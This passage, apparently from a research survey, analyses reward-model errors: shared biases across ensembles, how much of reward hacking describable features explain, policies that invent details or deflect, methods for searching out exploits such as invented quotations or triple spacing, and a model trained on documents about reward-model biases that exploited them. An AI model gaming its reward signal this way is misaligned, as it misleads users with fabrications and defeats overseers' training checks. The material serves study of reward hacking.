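Christian and colleagues measured agreement on the EloEverything items with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. τ averaged 0.29 between the human ranking and a reward model, which means they agreed on the order of about 64% of pairs. It averaged 0.55 between two reward models, or agreement on about 78% of pairs.

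If the models' errors were independent, two models would agree only because both partly follow human judgment. To see how much agreement that would give, assume that the values behind the rankings are normally distributed. Then τ corresponds to an ordinary correlation of

r = sin(πτ/2),

which is 0.44 between people and a model and 0.76 between two models. When two scores have nothing in common except their link to a third quantity, the correlation between them is the product of their correlations with it. Two reward models with independent errors should therefore have a correlation of 0.44 × 0.44, or about 0.19. That corresponds to a τ of 0.12, far below 0.55. Even two models that both matched the best one's agreement with people, a τ of 0.39, would reach only about 0.21.

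The same numbers give an estimate of how similar the errors are. Removing the part of each score that follows the human ranking leaves remainders with a correlation of

(0.76 − 0.19) / (1 − 0.19) ≈ 0.70.

This estimate depends on how well the human ranking represents true judgment. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that random noise in the measured quality looks exactly like an error shared by every reward model. Because the same noisy value is subtracted from all the scores, noise with variance τ² adds τ² to the variance of each model's measured error and to the covariance of each pair of errors (here τ is a standard deviation, not Kendall's τ).

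Suppose the models' errors were independent and a poor human ranking explained all of the apparent sharing. A correlation of 0.76 between models would then mean that each model has a correlation of √0.76, or 0.87, with true judgment. The human ranking's correlation with true judgment would have to be only 0.44/0.87, or about 0.50, so three quarters of its variance would be unrelated to what the reward models are meant to predict.

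Random voting is unlikely to cause that much noise, because the average item appeared in 479 comparisons, although a few appeared in only six. A more serious possibility is that the website's users and the reward models were given different questions. The users chose to take part and do not represent the public. They saw pictures, and each could decide what "rank higher" means. A person who ranks "Breathing" near the top may be thinking about what people need, while a reward model prompted for the greatest thing ever may reasonably score "Unconditional love" higher. Some of the estimated correlation of 0.70 therefore probably reflects this difference, but the data do not show how much.

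The ten models also have more in common than most reward models would, because they were built from only two families of language models and some come from the same developers. Christian and colleagues found that reward models built from the same language model ranked words more similarly, even after accounting for their positions on a public leaderboard.

### What averaging leaves behind

Ensembles provide another way to look for shared errors. An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, usually by averaging them. If J models have errors of variance σ² and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance of the average error is

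σ² · (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

With ρ = 1, averaging does nothing. The ensemble is as good as J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent models.

Afrin and Shihab found that four reward models were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. This implies that their errors have an average correlation of about 0.56, so averaging the four reduces the typical error by 18%, compared with 50% if the errors were independent. Adding more models with the same correlation could never make the ensemble equivalent to more than 1.8 independent models. But they measured quality with another learned model, so noise in that model's scores may account for some of the correlation.

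In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues separated some causes of shared errors. They pretrained five language models of the same design, changing only the random seed, which determined the starting parameters and the sample of training text. They then trained five reward models from each, again with different seeds, and repeated this for three tasks and three model sizes. On ordinary test data, the 25 reward models for a given task and size had almost the same accuracy, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points.

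On two of the tasks, two reward models with different pretraining seeds picked different winners from the same 16 responses more than half of the time. A model's winners also scored higher under reward models that shared its pretraining seed than under those that didn't. Part of the error therefore depends on the particular pretraining run. Ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds worked better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

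Other errors appeared in every member of an ensemble. Policies trained against an ensemble wrote summaries that were too short when the goal was factual accuracy and too long when the goal was quality, and assistants overused a few standard answer formats. In one example, every reward model in an ensemble gave a high score to a long reply that did not answer the user. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that ensembles reduce the exploitation of reward models but do not eliminate it. Similarly, *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble with a shared bias grows, the policy trained on it approaches the policy that is best for the biased average.

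Comparing reward models with each other cannot reveal the errors they all share. If every model overrates confident answers by one point, the scores are the same as if those answers were truly one point better and the models scored them correctly. Afrin and Shihab use this argument to prove that shared errors cannot be identified from the scores alone, without outside evidence about quality or further assumptions. Agreement between reward models is therefore not evidence that they are right, though disagreement is still a useful warning.

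### Shared errors and patterned errors

Errors can be shared across models without being patterned across inputs, and vice versa. Suppose a public dataset has wrong labels on a hundred randomly chosen responses, and every network trained on it memorizes them. The networks then all make the same hundred mistakes, but knowing fifty of them does not help anyone find the rest. In the math test, by contrast, the errors of DeBERTa and AllenAI-Llama-8B both follow length, but in opposite directions, so averaging the two models would cancel some of them.

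Still, shared errors usually indicate a pattern. Memorized labels can explain them only for responses in the training data. Separately trained networks must score a new response from its text alone, so if they keep making the same mistakes, they are probably responding to the same properties of the text.

The argument can be made precise by imagining many independent training runs. Let c(x) be the average error on response x over all possible runs, and write the errors of two runs as

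e₁(x) = c(x) + u₁(x) and e₂(x) = c(x) + u₂(x),

where u₁ and u₂ are the accidents of each run. Independent accidents have no covariance on average, so the expected covariance of e₁ and e₂ across responses is the variance of c. If the distribution of errors is permutation-invariant, c is the same for every response and this variance is zero. Shared errors between independent runs therefore contradict invariance. Real reward models often share training data, however, and accidents in the shared data would then enter c as well.

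A shuffle test of the first model's error can also use the second model's error as the feature. If the two errors had a correlation of 0.70 over 7,500 items, the result would lie about 60 standard deviations from the shuffled mean. But if both errors are measured against the same human ranking, random noise in that ranking enters both and creates a correlation by itself, so the test exaggerates the relation between the two models' errors. The same noise makes a relation between error and length harder to detect.

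Measuring each model's error against a different panel of raters removes the false correlation on average, provided the panels' mistakes are independent. Afrin and Shihab prove this and confirm it in simulations. Finding two measures of quality with independent mistakes is harder. When they compared two learned judges from different model families, the judges' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on math problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

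## How much of the error describable features explain

Reward models' errors vary with length, hedging and agreement with the user, so full permutation invariance fails. A weaker form of the assumption could still hold if a few describable features account for the whole pattern and the rest of the error is random. A searcher could then do no better than aim for those features.

### Invariance within groups of like responses

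Let t(x) be a list of features of a response, such as its length, whether it uses bullet points and whether it agrees with the user. The weaker hypothesis splits the error into two parts:

e(x) = g(t(x)) + r(x).

The first part, g, is the average error of all responses with the same features, so the remainder r averages zero within each group of responses that share features. The hypothesis is that p(r) = p(r∘φ) for every permutation φ that moves responses only within their groups. Igel and Toussaint's condition then becomes that two remainders must be equally probable if they have the same histogram in every group, whereas full invariance requires this whenever their overall histograms match.

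The exchange argument behind the no-free-lunch theorem then applies within each group. The searcher can use features to choose a group, but the search within it is blind. For example, suppose 100 of 1,000 responses have bullet points, and 20 of those are exploits, compared with 9 of the other 900. Starting with the bulleted responses finds an exploit in 101/21, or about 4.8, tries on average, while blind search through all 1,000 takes about 33. A searcher who knows nothing else about the bulleted responses cannot improve on the 4.8 average.

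The hypothesis means little until someone states the list of features. If the list is empty, all responses form one group, and the hypothesis reduces to full invariance. If the list is so detailed that no two responses share all their features, there is nothing to exchange, and the hypothesis is true of any errors.

Because r averages zero in every group, the variances add:

Var(e) = Var(g) + Var(r).

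The features explain a share Var(g)/Var(e) of the error's variance. Adding a feature splits groups into smaller ones, which can raise this share but never lower it. A low share can therefore mean either that the rest of the error is random or that the list of features is too short.

### The rise in error during training

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, measured how much the average error grows when a policy trains against a reward model, and how much of that growth a few features account for. They call the error "rent", borrowing the word from economics to mean reward that true quality does not justify.

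The policies and reward models came from three families of small language models, Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and OLMo 2, with 1 to 2 billion parameters each. The gold score, which stands in for true judgment, was the average of two larger public reward models' scores. It also labeled the training pairs, so human raters' mistakes don't contribute to these errors. All scores were on a common scale, in standard deviations of the starting policies' outputs. The best-of-n tests used all three families. Reinforcement learning ran for 600 steps, with three random seeds for each of the four pairings of a Qwen or Llama policy with a Qwen or Llama reward model.

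By the last step, 41% to 66% of the gain in the reward model's score was error. The gold score had stopped improving but had not collapsed.

To trace this error, Wang and colleagues wrote eight deterministic rewrites, each of which removes one behavior and leaves the rest of the text unchanged. The behaviors are formatting, repeated sentences, restating the prompt, template phrases, self-evaluation, concluding summaries, disclaimers and lists of resources. They then measure how much each rewrite changes the reward model's score and the gold score. If removing the formatting lowers the reward model's score by 0.3 and the gold score by 0.1, formatting accounts for 0.2 of the error. If the average error rose by 0.5 during training, formatting accounts for 40% of that rise.

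The rewrites barely change length, so measuring its share of the error requires another method. Responses from the three seeds differ in length at the same prompt and training step, and these differences give a slope of error on log length. Multiplying this slope by the growth in log length gives length's share of the error. For the Qwen policy with the Llama reward model, the slope is 0.15 for the score and 0.05 for the gold score, so 0.10 for the error. Average length grew from 218 to 847 tokens, an increase of about 1.36 in log length, which accounts for roughly 0.14 standard deviations of error.

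| Policy and reward model | Score gain that is error | Rise in error explained by all rewrites | Rise in error associated with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Qwen | 41% | 30% | 22% |
| Qwen, Llama | 43% | 6% | 30% |
| Llama, Qwen | 61% | 12% | 14% |
| Llama, Llama | 66% | 9% | 22% |

Rewrites and length together account for at most about half of the rise, in the first pairing, and only about a quarter in the third. These sums are rough because formatted answers tend to be long, so the shares overlap, and because the length estimate is only a correlation. Formatting alone accounts for 35% of the rise in the first pairing, more than all eight rewrites together, because some behaviors have negative shares. For example, concluding summaries usually raise the gold score more than the reward model's score, so removing them increases the error.

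For the Llama policy, formatting accounts for 8% of the rise with the Qwen reward model. With the Llama reward model, formatting accounts for at most 4% and lists of resources for about 5%. It is unclear whether these figures apply to larger models. Wang and colleagues found that formatting also became more common during preference training in three public model series with 7 or 8 billion parameters, by 15 to 24 percentage points, but they did not estimate how much of the error it accounts for.

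### Why best-of-n and reinforcement learning differ

With best-of-n, by contrast, formatting explained none of the excess error in up to 256 draws from the starting policies, even in the pairing where it explained 35% under reinforcement learning. All eight rewrites together explained between −29% and 3%. During reinforcement learning, formatting's share in that pairing rose from −20% at step 100 to 35% by step 600, so the policy learned to exploit formatting gradually.

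Part of the contrast comes from the amount of optimization. Best-of-256 has a KL divergence of at most 4.5 nats, while the trained policies ended between 112 and 261 nats from their starting points. With both methods at 4 nats, error made up 24% to 37% of the score gain under best-of-n and a smaller share under reinforcement learning in three of the four pairings, although the reinforcement learning estimates are imprecise.

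The best-of-n figures are close to what errors without any pattern would give. The reward models' scores have a correlation of about 0.71 with the gold score. If both scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, selection should raise the gold score by 0.71 points for each point it raises the reward model's score. The other 29% of the gain in the reward model's score is error.

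The split into g and r suggests a further reason for the difference. Best-of-n scores the responses it chooses from, so it keeps those with a high remainder, even if the remainder is random. Wang and colleagues tested the trained policies on 500 prompts held out of training, so the policies had never received a score for any answer to them. If the remainder is random within groups, a policy cannot favor answers with a high remainder on a new prompt, and the remainders of its answers average zero. A random remainder therefore adds nothing to the rise in error on new prompts, which must come entirely from features, including any that nobody has described.

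So the half or more of the rise that remains unexplained comes from features that haven't been described, rather than from random error. This argument applies only to the average error. Errors on individual responses may still vary randomly around that average, and this could account for most of the variance. The missing features may also be hard to put into words, because a policy can learn any property that consistently affects the score. Some may reflect errors in the gold score, which is also learned. The measured error is the difference between the two scores, so it also rises when a policy drifts toward answers the gold score underrates.

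### Fabrication, deflection and flattery

Two of the missing features concern what an answer claims. Wang and colleagues asked the policies about 300 nonexistent studies, laws, novels, prizes, towns and companies, where the honest answer is that the policy cannot verify the item. They also asked 300 ordinary factual questions. A language-model judge classified the answers.

| Policy and reward model | Correct answer | No answer | Invents details |
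|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Llama before training | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Qwen, Qwen | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Llama, Qwen | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Qwen, Llama | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama, Llama | 2% | 98% | 30% |

The first two columns of figures are for the ordinary questions and the last is for the nonexistent items. Policies trained against the Qwen reward model answer nearly everything and make up facts when they lack them. Those trained against the Llama reward model deflect, typically by explaining how to look the answer up. Both reward models had 79.8% accuracy on held-out pairs, and neither can verify facts. Their errors still follow different features, so each reward model needs its own g. The Qwen model learns faster, so Wang and colleagues matched the accuracies by training it on only 3,000 pairs, compared with 20,000 for Llama. The amount of training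 may explain some of the difference.

The scores mostly predict what the policies learned. On answers written before training, the Qwen reward model scored invented details 0.46 to 0.73 standard deviations above honest uncertainty. The Llama reward model did not score invented details higher on the Qwen policy's answers. It did score them 0.56 higher on the Llama policy's answers, yet that policy invented less after training. Deflection, which this comparison leaves out, may have scored higher than both.

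The gold score marks invented details down by about 0.8 to 1.1 standard deviations before training, but it is also a model with errors. Lamparth and colleagues describe an outside audit of one of its two components, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. Of 17 candidate attributes, the audit found 10 that this model rewards and a strong language-model judge disfavors, including hallucinated supporting details and a made-up quotation from a named official. Where the gold score and a small reward model both reward such details, the true error is probably larger than the measured one.

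Flattery, by contrast, changed little. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the policy's tendency to follow the user stayed within 9 percentage points of its starting level in every pairing, even though responses that adopted the answer had errors 0.37 to 1.37 standard deviations higher than responses that did not. Their errors were higher because their gold scores were 0.40 to 1.43 lower, while the reward models scored both kinds of response about the same. The policy therefore gained nothing by flattering more. The reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested scored agreement higher on some prompts, and there best-of-n did increase it.

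An error may not grow during training even if the reward model rewards it. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers planted known biases in a language-model judge and trained policies against it on two sets of prompts. The policies learned to exploit biases toward certain words and self-praise on both sets, but did not exploit a bias toward a certain tone on one set or a certain format on the other. The researchers suspect that the policies rarely produced that tone or format, so training seldom had an example to reinforce. Measuring only the errors that grow during training therefore misses some patterned errors.

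### Looking for the missing features

If much of the error could be described but hasn't been, a better search should find more of it. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, had a language model look for new patterns while a 35-billion-parameter policy was training. Every five steps, the language model read 32 recent responses with their scores and could add one penalty for an undesirable behavior that the reward model seemed to favor. In a clinical counseling task, it found 20 such behaviors in 200 steps.

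Without penalties, over 90% of the policy's final counseling replies showed at least one of these behaviors, with more than four per reply on average. The share that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. In a creative writing task, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. None of Wang and colleagues' eight rewrites would remove that word or the theme behind it.

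The penalties also improved the answers. Late in training, the average score on an outside counseling benchmark was 3.84 with penalties and 3.39 without, and on a writing benchmark it was 60.8 with penalties and 56.0 without. Penalizing harmless quirks would be unlikely to have raised these scores, so at least some of the patterns reflected real error. Baldo and colleagues did not measure how much of the error the patterns explain. Some of the harm also falls outside the error as defined here, because a single reply that begins with "Okay" is fine and only the repetition across replies is a fault.

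How much a description explains depends on the model that writes it. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to describe why a reward model scores one response above another. They tested each description with two edits. Adding the described behavior to the lower-scoring response should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring response should lower that response's score. For FsfairX, the reward model that preferred the false answer about autumn leaves, 32% of a 4-billion-parameter explainer's descriptions initially passed both tests, and 48% passed after further training on the results of such tests. The accuracy of predicting FsfairX's preferences from the descriptions rose from 74% to 92%. The reward model had not changed, so some of the initial failures were due to the explainer. The explainer is given the higher-scoring response's identity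 before it writes, which makes the 92% less impressive. The descriptions also concern the whole score, including the parts that reflect real quality.

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained 25 reward models on different parts of the same human preference data, so that each pair of responses was new to five of them. They then used a small neural network to predict how much probability those five would give to the human's choice. Its inputs were a fixed list of 84 features, such as length, emotion, politeness and sycophancy, along with data about the users and the models that wrote the responses. The network explained 52% of the variance in this probability on one dataset and 38% on the other.

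Features that people rightly value also help to predict the reward models' choices, so these percentages are not shares of the error either. They also cannot be compared directly with Wang and colleagues' shares, which concern a rise in the average. They suggest that a list of 84 features is still too short or that much of the scatter is random, but the data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

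### Penalizing one feature

Lamparth and colleagues split the score in a similar way, with a weight for each feature:

R̂(x) = w₁t₁(x) + … + w_k t_k(x) + s(x).

The weights are those that give the best linear fit on a particular set of responses, so the remainder s is uncorrelated with every feature (if the features are centered on zero). This is a much weaker property than random placement. Suppose that length takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, and that a reward model overrates both the shortest and the longest answers by one point. The best linear weight for length is zero, so the whole error ends up in the remainder, even though length predicts it exactly.

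The weights also change with the set of responses. Lamparth and colleagues tested a published correction that estimates the effect of length on the score and subtracts it. Across five reward models, the correction reduced the average absolute correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037 over a mixed set of prompts. But among responses to the same prompt, which best-of-n compares, the correlation rose from 0.103 to 0.116. A feature can therefore seem to explain almost nothing in a test and still affect which response best-of-n selects.

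Features are also correlated, so a penalty on one may push the policy toward another. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. To demonstrate it, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy against the Skywork reward model described above and subtracted a penalty for each token from the reward. They used three penalty levels, including zero, with four random seeds for each.

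With the strongest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed at about 61%. But on trivia questions, the policy's average stated confidence rose from 80% to 84% while its accuracy fell from 56% to 41%. Its confidence also became a poorer guide to which answers were right. Training without the penalty had left both confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change.

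Lamparth and colleagues argue that a policy under pressure to be brief drops hedges first because they take up words and reward models give them lower scores. This fits the evidence on hedging from edited pairs. However, they did not test whether the reward model's preference for confidence drove the change, and the length penalty alone might have removed hedges because they add words. The size of the loss in trivia accuracy is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of 29% to 52% for accuracy under the strongest penalty. The experiment used only one policy and one reward model.

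If the explanation is right, the share of error that a feature accounts for can change when a length penalty is added, even if the reward model stays the same. Confidence did not rise in the runs without a penalty, so a decomposition like Wang and colleagues' would have attributed almost none of the rise in error to it. The preference for confident answers could have been there all along, with no effect until the penalty lowered the reward for longer answers.

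## How structured errors shorten the search for exploits

How many tries a pattern in a reward model's errors can save depends on the search method as well as on the errors.

### Four searchers

Blind search, the least informed method, draws strings of tokens uniformly at random. It takes (|X| + 1)/(n + 1) tries on average to find one of the n exploits, wherever they lie. Nearly all of the strings it draws are gibberish.

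Best-of-n sampling draws responses from a language model instead of using random strings. The responses are fluent and mostly answer the prompt, but the language model has no information about the reward model. If a share q of its responses are exploits, finding one takes 1/q draws on average. That can be far fewer draws than with random strings if the reward model overrates confident falsehoods, because fluent text then contains many exploits. It can be far more if the reward model overrates odd strings of symbols, which a language model rarely produces.

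Policy training also uses only the scores of the policy's own samples. Unlike in best-of-n, each score also changes the probability of other responses, because the update changes parameters that the policy uses for all of them. If bulleted answers about gardening score well, the policy starts to write bulleted answers about taxes too.

Gradient search requires the reward model's weights. A network represents each token as a list of numbers, called its embedding. Let Gᵢ be the gradient of the score with respect to the embedding at position i of a response. Replacing the token u at that position with the token v changes the score by approximately

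(E_v − E_u) · Gᵢ,

where E_v and E_u are the two embeddings. One forward and one backward pass through the network give Gᵢ for every position, at about the cost of three ordinary evaluations. For a response of 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 128,000, that yields 12.8 million estimated score changes. The estimates are rough, because a gradient describes small steps and replacing a token is a large one. A practical method therefore computes the actual scores of the most promising replacements before it chooses one.

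The no-free-lunch theorem covers random string search, best-of-n and policy training because all three get information about the scorer only from the scores of responses already tried. If scores were invariant under permutation, a policy would gain nothing by sampling responses similar to its earlier high-scoring ones. Gradient search falls outside the theorem, but the gradient points toward higher scores rather than larger errors, and it often leads to text that no policy would write, as it did for Kwa and colleagues.

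### When it pays to search nearby

Policy training and most other guided searches assume that responses similar to a good find are worth trying. Wallace proves when this is true. The proof uses costs, so lower values are better and the best possible value is 0. Let p(k) be the share of all inputs with cost k, and let pn(k, j) be the probability that a random neighbor of an input with cost k has cost j. The central quantity compares the two:

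r(k, δ) = [pn(k, k − δ) + pn(k, k + δ)] / [p(k − δ) + p(k + δ)].

If r(k, δ) is 3, costs that differ from k by δ are three times as common among the neighbors as among all inputs.

A random neighbor is at least as likely to be an improvement as a random input if four conditions hold:

- r(k, δ) never rises as δ grows, so neighbors tend to have similar costs.
- Among neighbors whose cost differs by δ, the better ones make up at least as large a share as they do among all inputs.
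- The current input is already fairly good. Its cost is at most half of the level below which better inputs become steadily rarer.
- Neighbors do not tie with the current input too often. It is enough that ties are no more common among neighbors than elsewhere, or that r averages at least 1 over the possible improvements.

Wallace gives a counterexample for dropping each condition. The search needs a good starting input because a terrible input's neighbors resemble it, while almost any random draw would be better. Under permutation invariance, r is practically 1 at every distance, so searching nearby is the same as searching blindly.

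One of Wallace's examples is a logic problem with 50 true-or-false variables and 100 clauses, where the goal is to violate as few clauses as possible. Changing one variable affects only four clauses, so assignments that differ in one variable violate similar numbers of clauses. A random assignment violates 25 clauses on average. If the current assignment violates 10, a random assignment is better about once in 23,000 tries (probability 0.000043). Changing one random variable improves it with probability of about 0.08 by Wallace's formulas, roughly 1,800 times as often. (The paper prints 0.76, but its formulas give that as the probability of making the assignment worse.) From a typical assignment with 25 violations, a random assignment is more likely to be an improvement than a change to one variable.

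This argument applies only if the search has a graded quantity to follow. A function that is 1 for exploits and 0 for everything else gives no sign that the search is getting close. The score is graded, but following it alone also leads toward good answers. A search for exploits does better if it also has an estimate of true quality, because it can then follow the error itself. Wallace tested the conditions on logic problems and delivery routes, not on reward models. The proof about long sequences of steps also uses a simplified search that, unlike real searches, never gets stuck at an input better than all its neighbors.

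### What a good guess is worth

Suppose one response in a million is an exploit, but the rate rises to one in 100 when the searcher writes a certain rare feature into the response. Blind search takes about a million tries, each including a check of true quality, while a searcher who knows the feature needs about 100.

A searcher with a list of 20 candidate features can first test each one by scoring 63 responses with it and 63 without it, or 126 in all. If a feature raises the average score by half a standard deviation and leaves quality unchanged, this comparison has an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. The tests take 2,520 tries and the draws that follow take 100, for a total of about 2,600, which is about 380 times fewer than blind search. A false alarm among the other 19 features would add a few hundred draws.

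The searcher could also skip the tests and write the 20 features into responses in turn until an exploit turned up, which would take about 2,000 tries on average. Testing first is faster when exploits are rarer. If the right feature raised the exploit rate only to one in 10,000, trying the features in turn would take about 200,000 tries, and testing first would take about 12,500.

Being able to add the feature to a response matters as much as guessing which feature to add. If one response in 100 with the feature is an exploit and the overall rate of exploits is one in a million, at most one response in 10,000 has the feature naturally. Collecting 63 such responses without adding the feature would take at least 630,000 draws.

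If the right feature is not on the list, the tests are wasted and the whole blind search is still to come. The loss is only 2,520 tries in a million, so testing is worthwhile on average if the list has even a one-in-400 chance of containing the feature. But the average saving is much smaller than the best case suggests. If the list contains the feature with probability q, and the tests always detect it, the average number of tries is

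2,520 + 100q + 1,000,000(1 − q).

With q = 0.5 this is about 503,000, so a searcher who is right half of the time is only twice as fast on average. Even one who is right 90% of the time is only about ten times as fast, because the failures take so long that they account for most of the average.

### Drift is not exploitation

Researchers often compare best-of-n with policy training by the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n they use log n − (n − 1)/n, which follows from a simple case. Suppose that the policy has so many possible responses that draws never repeat and scores never tie. Let u be the share of the policy's responses that score lower than a given one. For a single draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws it has density nuⁿ⁻¹, so the KL divergence is

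∫₀¹ nuⁿ⁻¹ log(nuⁿ⁻¹) du = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula log n − (n − 1)/n is in general only an upper bound on the KL divergence of the best-of-n policy from the original policy. If the original policy has two equally likely responses, the divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, for any number of draws, but the formula gives 5.9 nats for a thousand. The formula is accurate when draws rarely repeat a response. If no response has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For a thousand draws, the excess is below 0.1 nats if every response has a probability under 1 in 20 million, which is realistic for long answers but not for one-word answers.

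The bound grows with the logarithm of n, so selection cannot move a policy far. Reaching 64 nats by selection would take at least 1.7 × 10²⁸ samples for each prompt. The policies that Wang and colleagues trained in their study of rent passed 64 nats within 600 steps. Each step used 64 prompts with eight samples each, so a 600-step run took 307,200 samples, or about 31 for each of the 10,000 training prompts.

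KL divergence measures how much the policy has changed, not how much it exploits the reward model, so it doesn't show that training was equivalent to searching through 10²⁸ draws. The divergence adds up over tokens, so slight changes of wording throughout a long answer produce a large total. Even at the end of these runs, the total was less than one nat per token. As Gao and colleagues point out, a change unrelated to reward increases the divergence without affecting the score or true quality, while a small, targeted change can transform a policy's behavior while adding little divergence. They advise against using KL divergence to compare different methods.

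Their own curves from 2022 illustrate the problem. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward followed

- d(α − βd) for best-of-n, which peaks at d = α/(2β), and
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning, which peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1),

where α and β are fitted separately for each method. The team chose the best-of-n formula from data on up to 1,000 draws and then used it to predict the results for up to 60,000. Measured by KL divergence, reinforcement learning was much slower both to improve answers and to spoil them. When the team plotted gold reward against the reward model's score instead, the two methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between score and gold reward, but its gold reward peaked higher.

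Those results do not suggest that training finds exploits before it finds good answers. A more capable policy did not exploit the reward model sooner, either. When the policy had 6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion, the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between the reward model's score and the gold reward was almost the same. However, the experiments used GPT-3 series models, and Gao and colleagues warned that their laws might not hold for policies that can deliberately manipulate a reward model.

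More recently, Aouad and colleagues derived a limit on how much true quality drift can buy. If true rewards are independent, as their model assumes, and have standard deviation σ, a policy that learns from M comparisons and drifts by K nats can gain at most

σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With 20,000 comparisons and p = 1, the logarithm is 10.6, so drift beyond 10.6 nats does not raise the limit. Independence leaves out most of what a real reward model learns about responses that nobody compared, so real policies may keep improving for longer. But the result gives a reason to expect that a policy far beyond this point is gaining score faster than quality.

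### Searching for biases in plain language

A search can also look for features instead of individual responses. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) built such a search for the audit of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B mentioned earlier. The search needs only the reward model's scores, not its weights.

Six open language models write responses to prompts on one topic, and the reward model scores them. Another language model reads the scored responses and proposes features that are more common among the high-scoring ones. To test a feature, a rewriting model adds it to existing responses and changes as little else as possible. The search records how much the edit raises the score on average, and how often a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers the edited version. A feature counts as a bias if the score rises and the judge prefers the edited version less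 than half the time. After each round, the search keeps the features with the best combinations of these two numbers, has a language model write four variations of each, and tests those.

This procedure looks for edits that raise the score while lowering a separate estimate of quality, so it comes close to following the reward model's error directly. Like the searcher with 20 candidates, it also adds features to the text instead of waiting for them to appear.

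The search found that the reward model often prefers responses with three spaces between words. It reached this feature in four stages, starting from one sampled response that happened to contain a typo.

| Stage | Feature | Change in score | Judge prefers edited version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
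| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

The first variation made the score worse. A search that accepted only improvements would have rejected it and might never have reached the spacing. This search discards at most 40% of its candidates for low scores in each round, so some unpromising ones survive. Unlike Wallace's random neighbors, the variations also reflect which features belong together, because a language model writes them. The last variation lowered the score gain but made the edited text much less acceptable to the judge, so it was a clearer bias.

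The audit's 17 candidate biases came from seven of the 20 topics searched, and the 10 confirmed ones had statistically significant effects on both the reward model and the judge on new prompts. After the search found the made-up quotation from a named official, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy suspected a broader bias and wrote their own description, which asked for specific invented details that were not obviously wrong. Adding such details raised the reward model's score by 2.52 on average, which corresponds to a predicted 93% chance that a person prefers the invented version. The judge preferred it only 16% of the time. This narrow exploit led directly to a much larger family of exploits, which could not happen if errors were placed at random.

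He and colleagues found candidate biases with even less data. They identified six potential ways to exploit another reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, from explanations of 50 response pairs it had scored, including redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and numerical statements of uncertainty.

### Repeated rounds against a single round

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy also compared searching in rounds with a one-shot search that tested all its candidate features at once. Each search proposed 320 features. One search used three rounds with eight variations of each surviving candidate, and another used five rounds with four variations. The five-round search did best and the one-shot search did worst.

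The comparison is fair in how much testing each search did. By the published settings, the five-round search needed at most about 10% more tests of a feature on a prompt than the one-shot search, even though it retested surviving features. But each version ran only once because of the cost, and only six topics produced any confirmed biases. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy say that firm conclusions would need more runs.

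Searches that make the same number of proposals can also use different numbers of tokens. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) examined 600 runs in which a language model repeatedly edited the best computer programs found so far. A proposal used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, because the prompt had to include earlier programs, while an independently written program used only 4,000 to 6,000. When both approaches had the same number of tokens, repeated editing beat independent sampling by 5% or less in 12 of 15 combinations of task and method. In the other three, all on the same geometry problem, it won by 23% to 28%.

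These small margins may understate the value of editing, since its results were still improving at the largest budget tested. That probably matters less for the bias search, where calls to the judge are the main expense. But the experiments show that feedback can add little even when a problem has plenty of structure. On most of the tasks, a fresh program was almost as good as an edited one and much cheaper.

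### Exploits learned from documents

A policy might not need to search for exploits if it has been trained on text describing the reward model's errors. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues invented 52 biases and trained a language model on documents that presented them as established facts about reward models. One of these biases was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, even when it is inappropriate.

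After only reading the documents, the model showed the described behaviors about as often as the original Claude 3.5 Haiku did. The team then trained it to exploit 47 of the biases, first with example responses and then with reinforcement learning against a simulated reward model that had those biases. Exploiting the other five earned no reward, and the team removed example responses where those biases could have applied. The model still began to exploit the five.

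The model also acted on biases it first encountered in a prompt. In one test, it received several news articles, one of which reported that reward models favor code blocks. When asked about a new solar panel described in a different article, it put part of its answer in a pointless code block.

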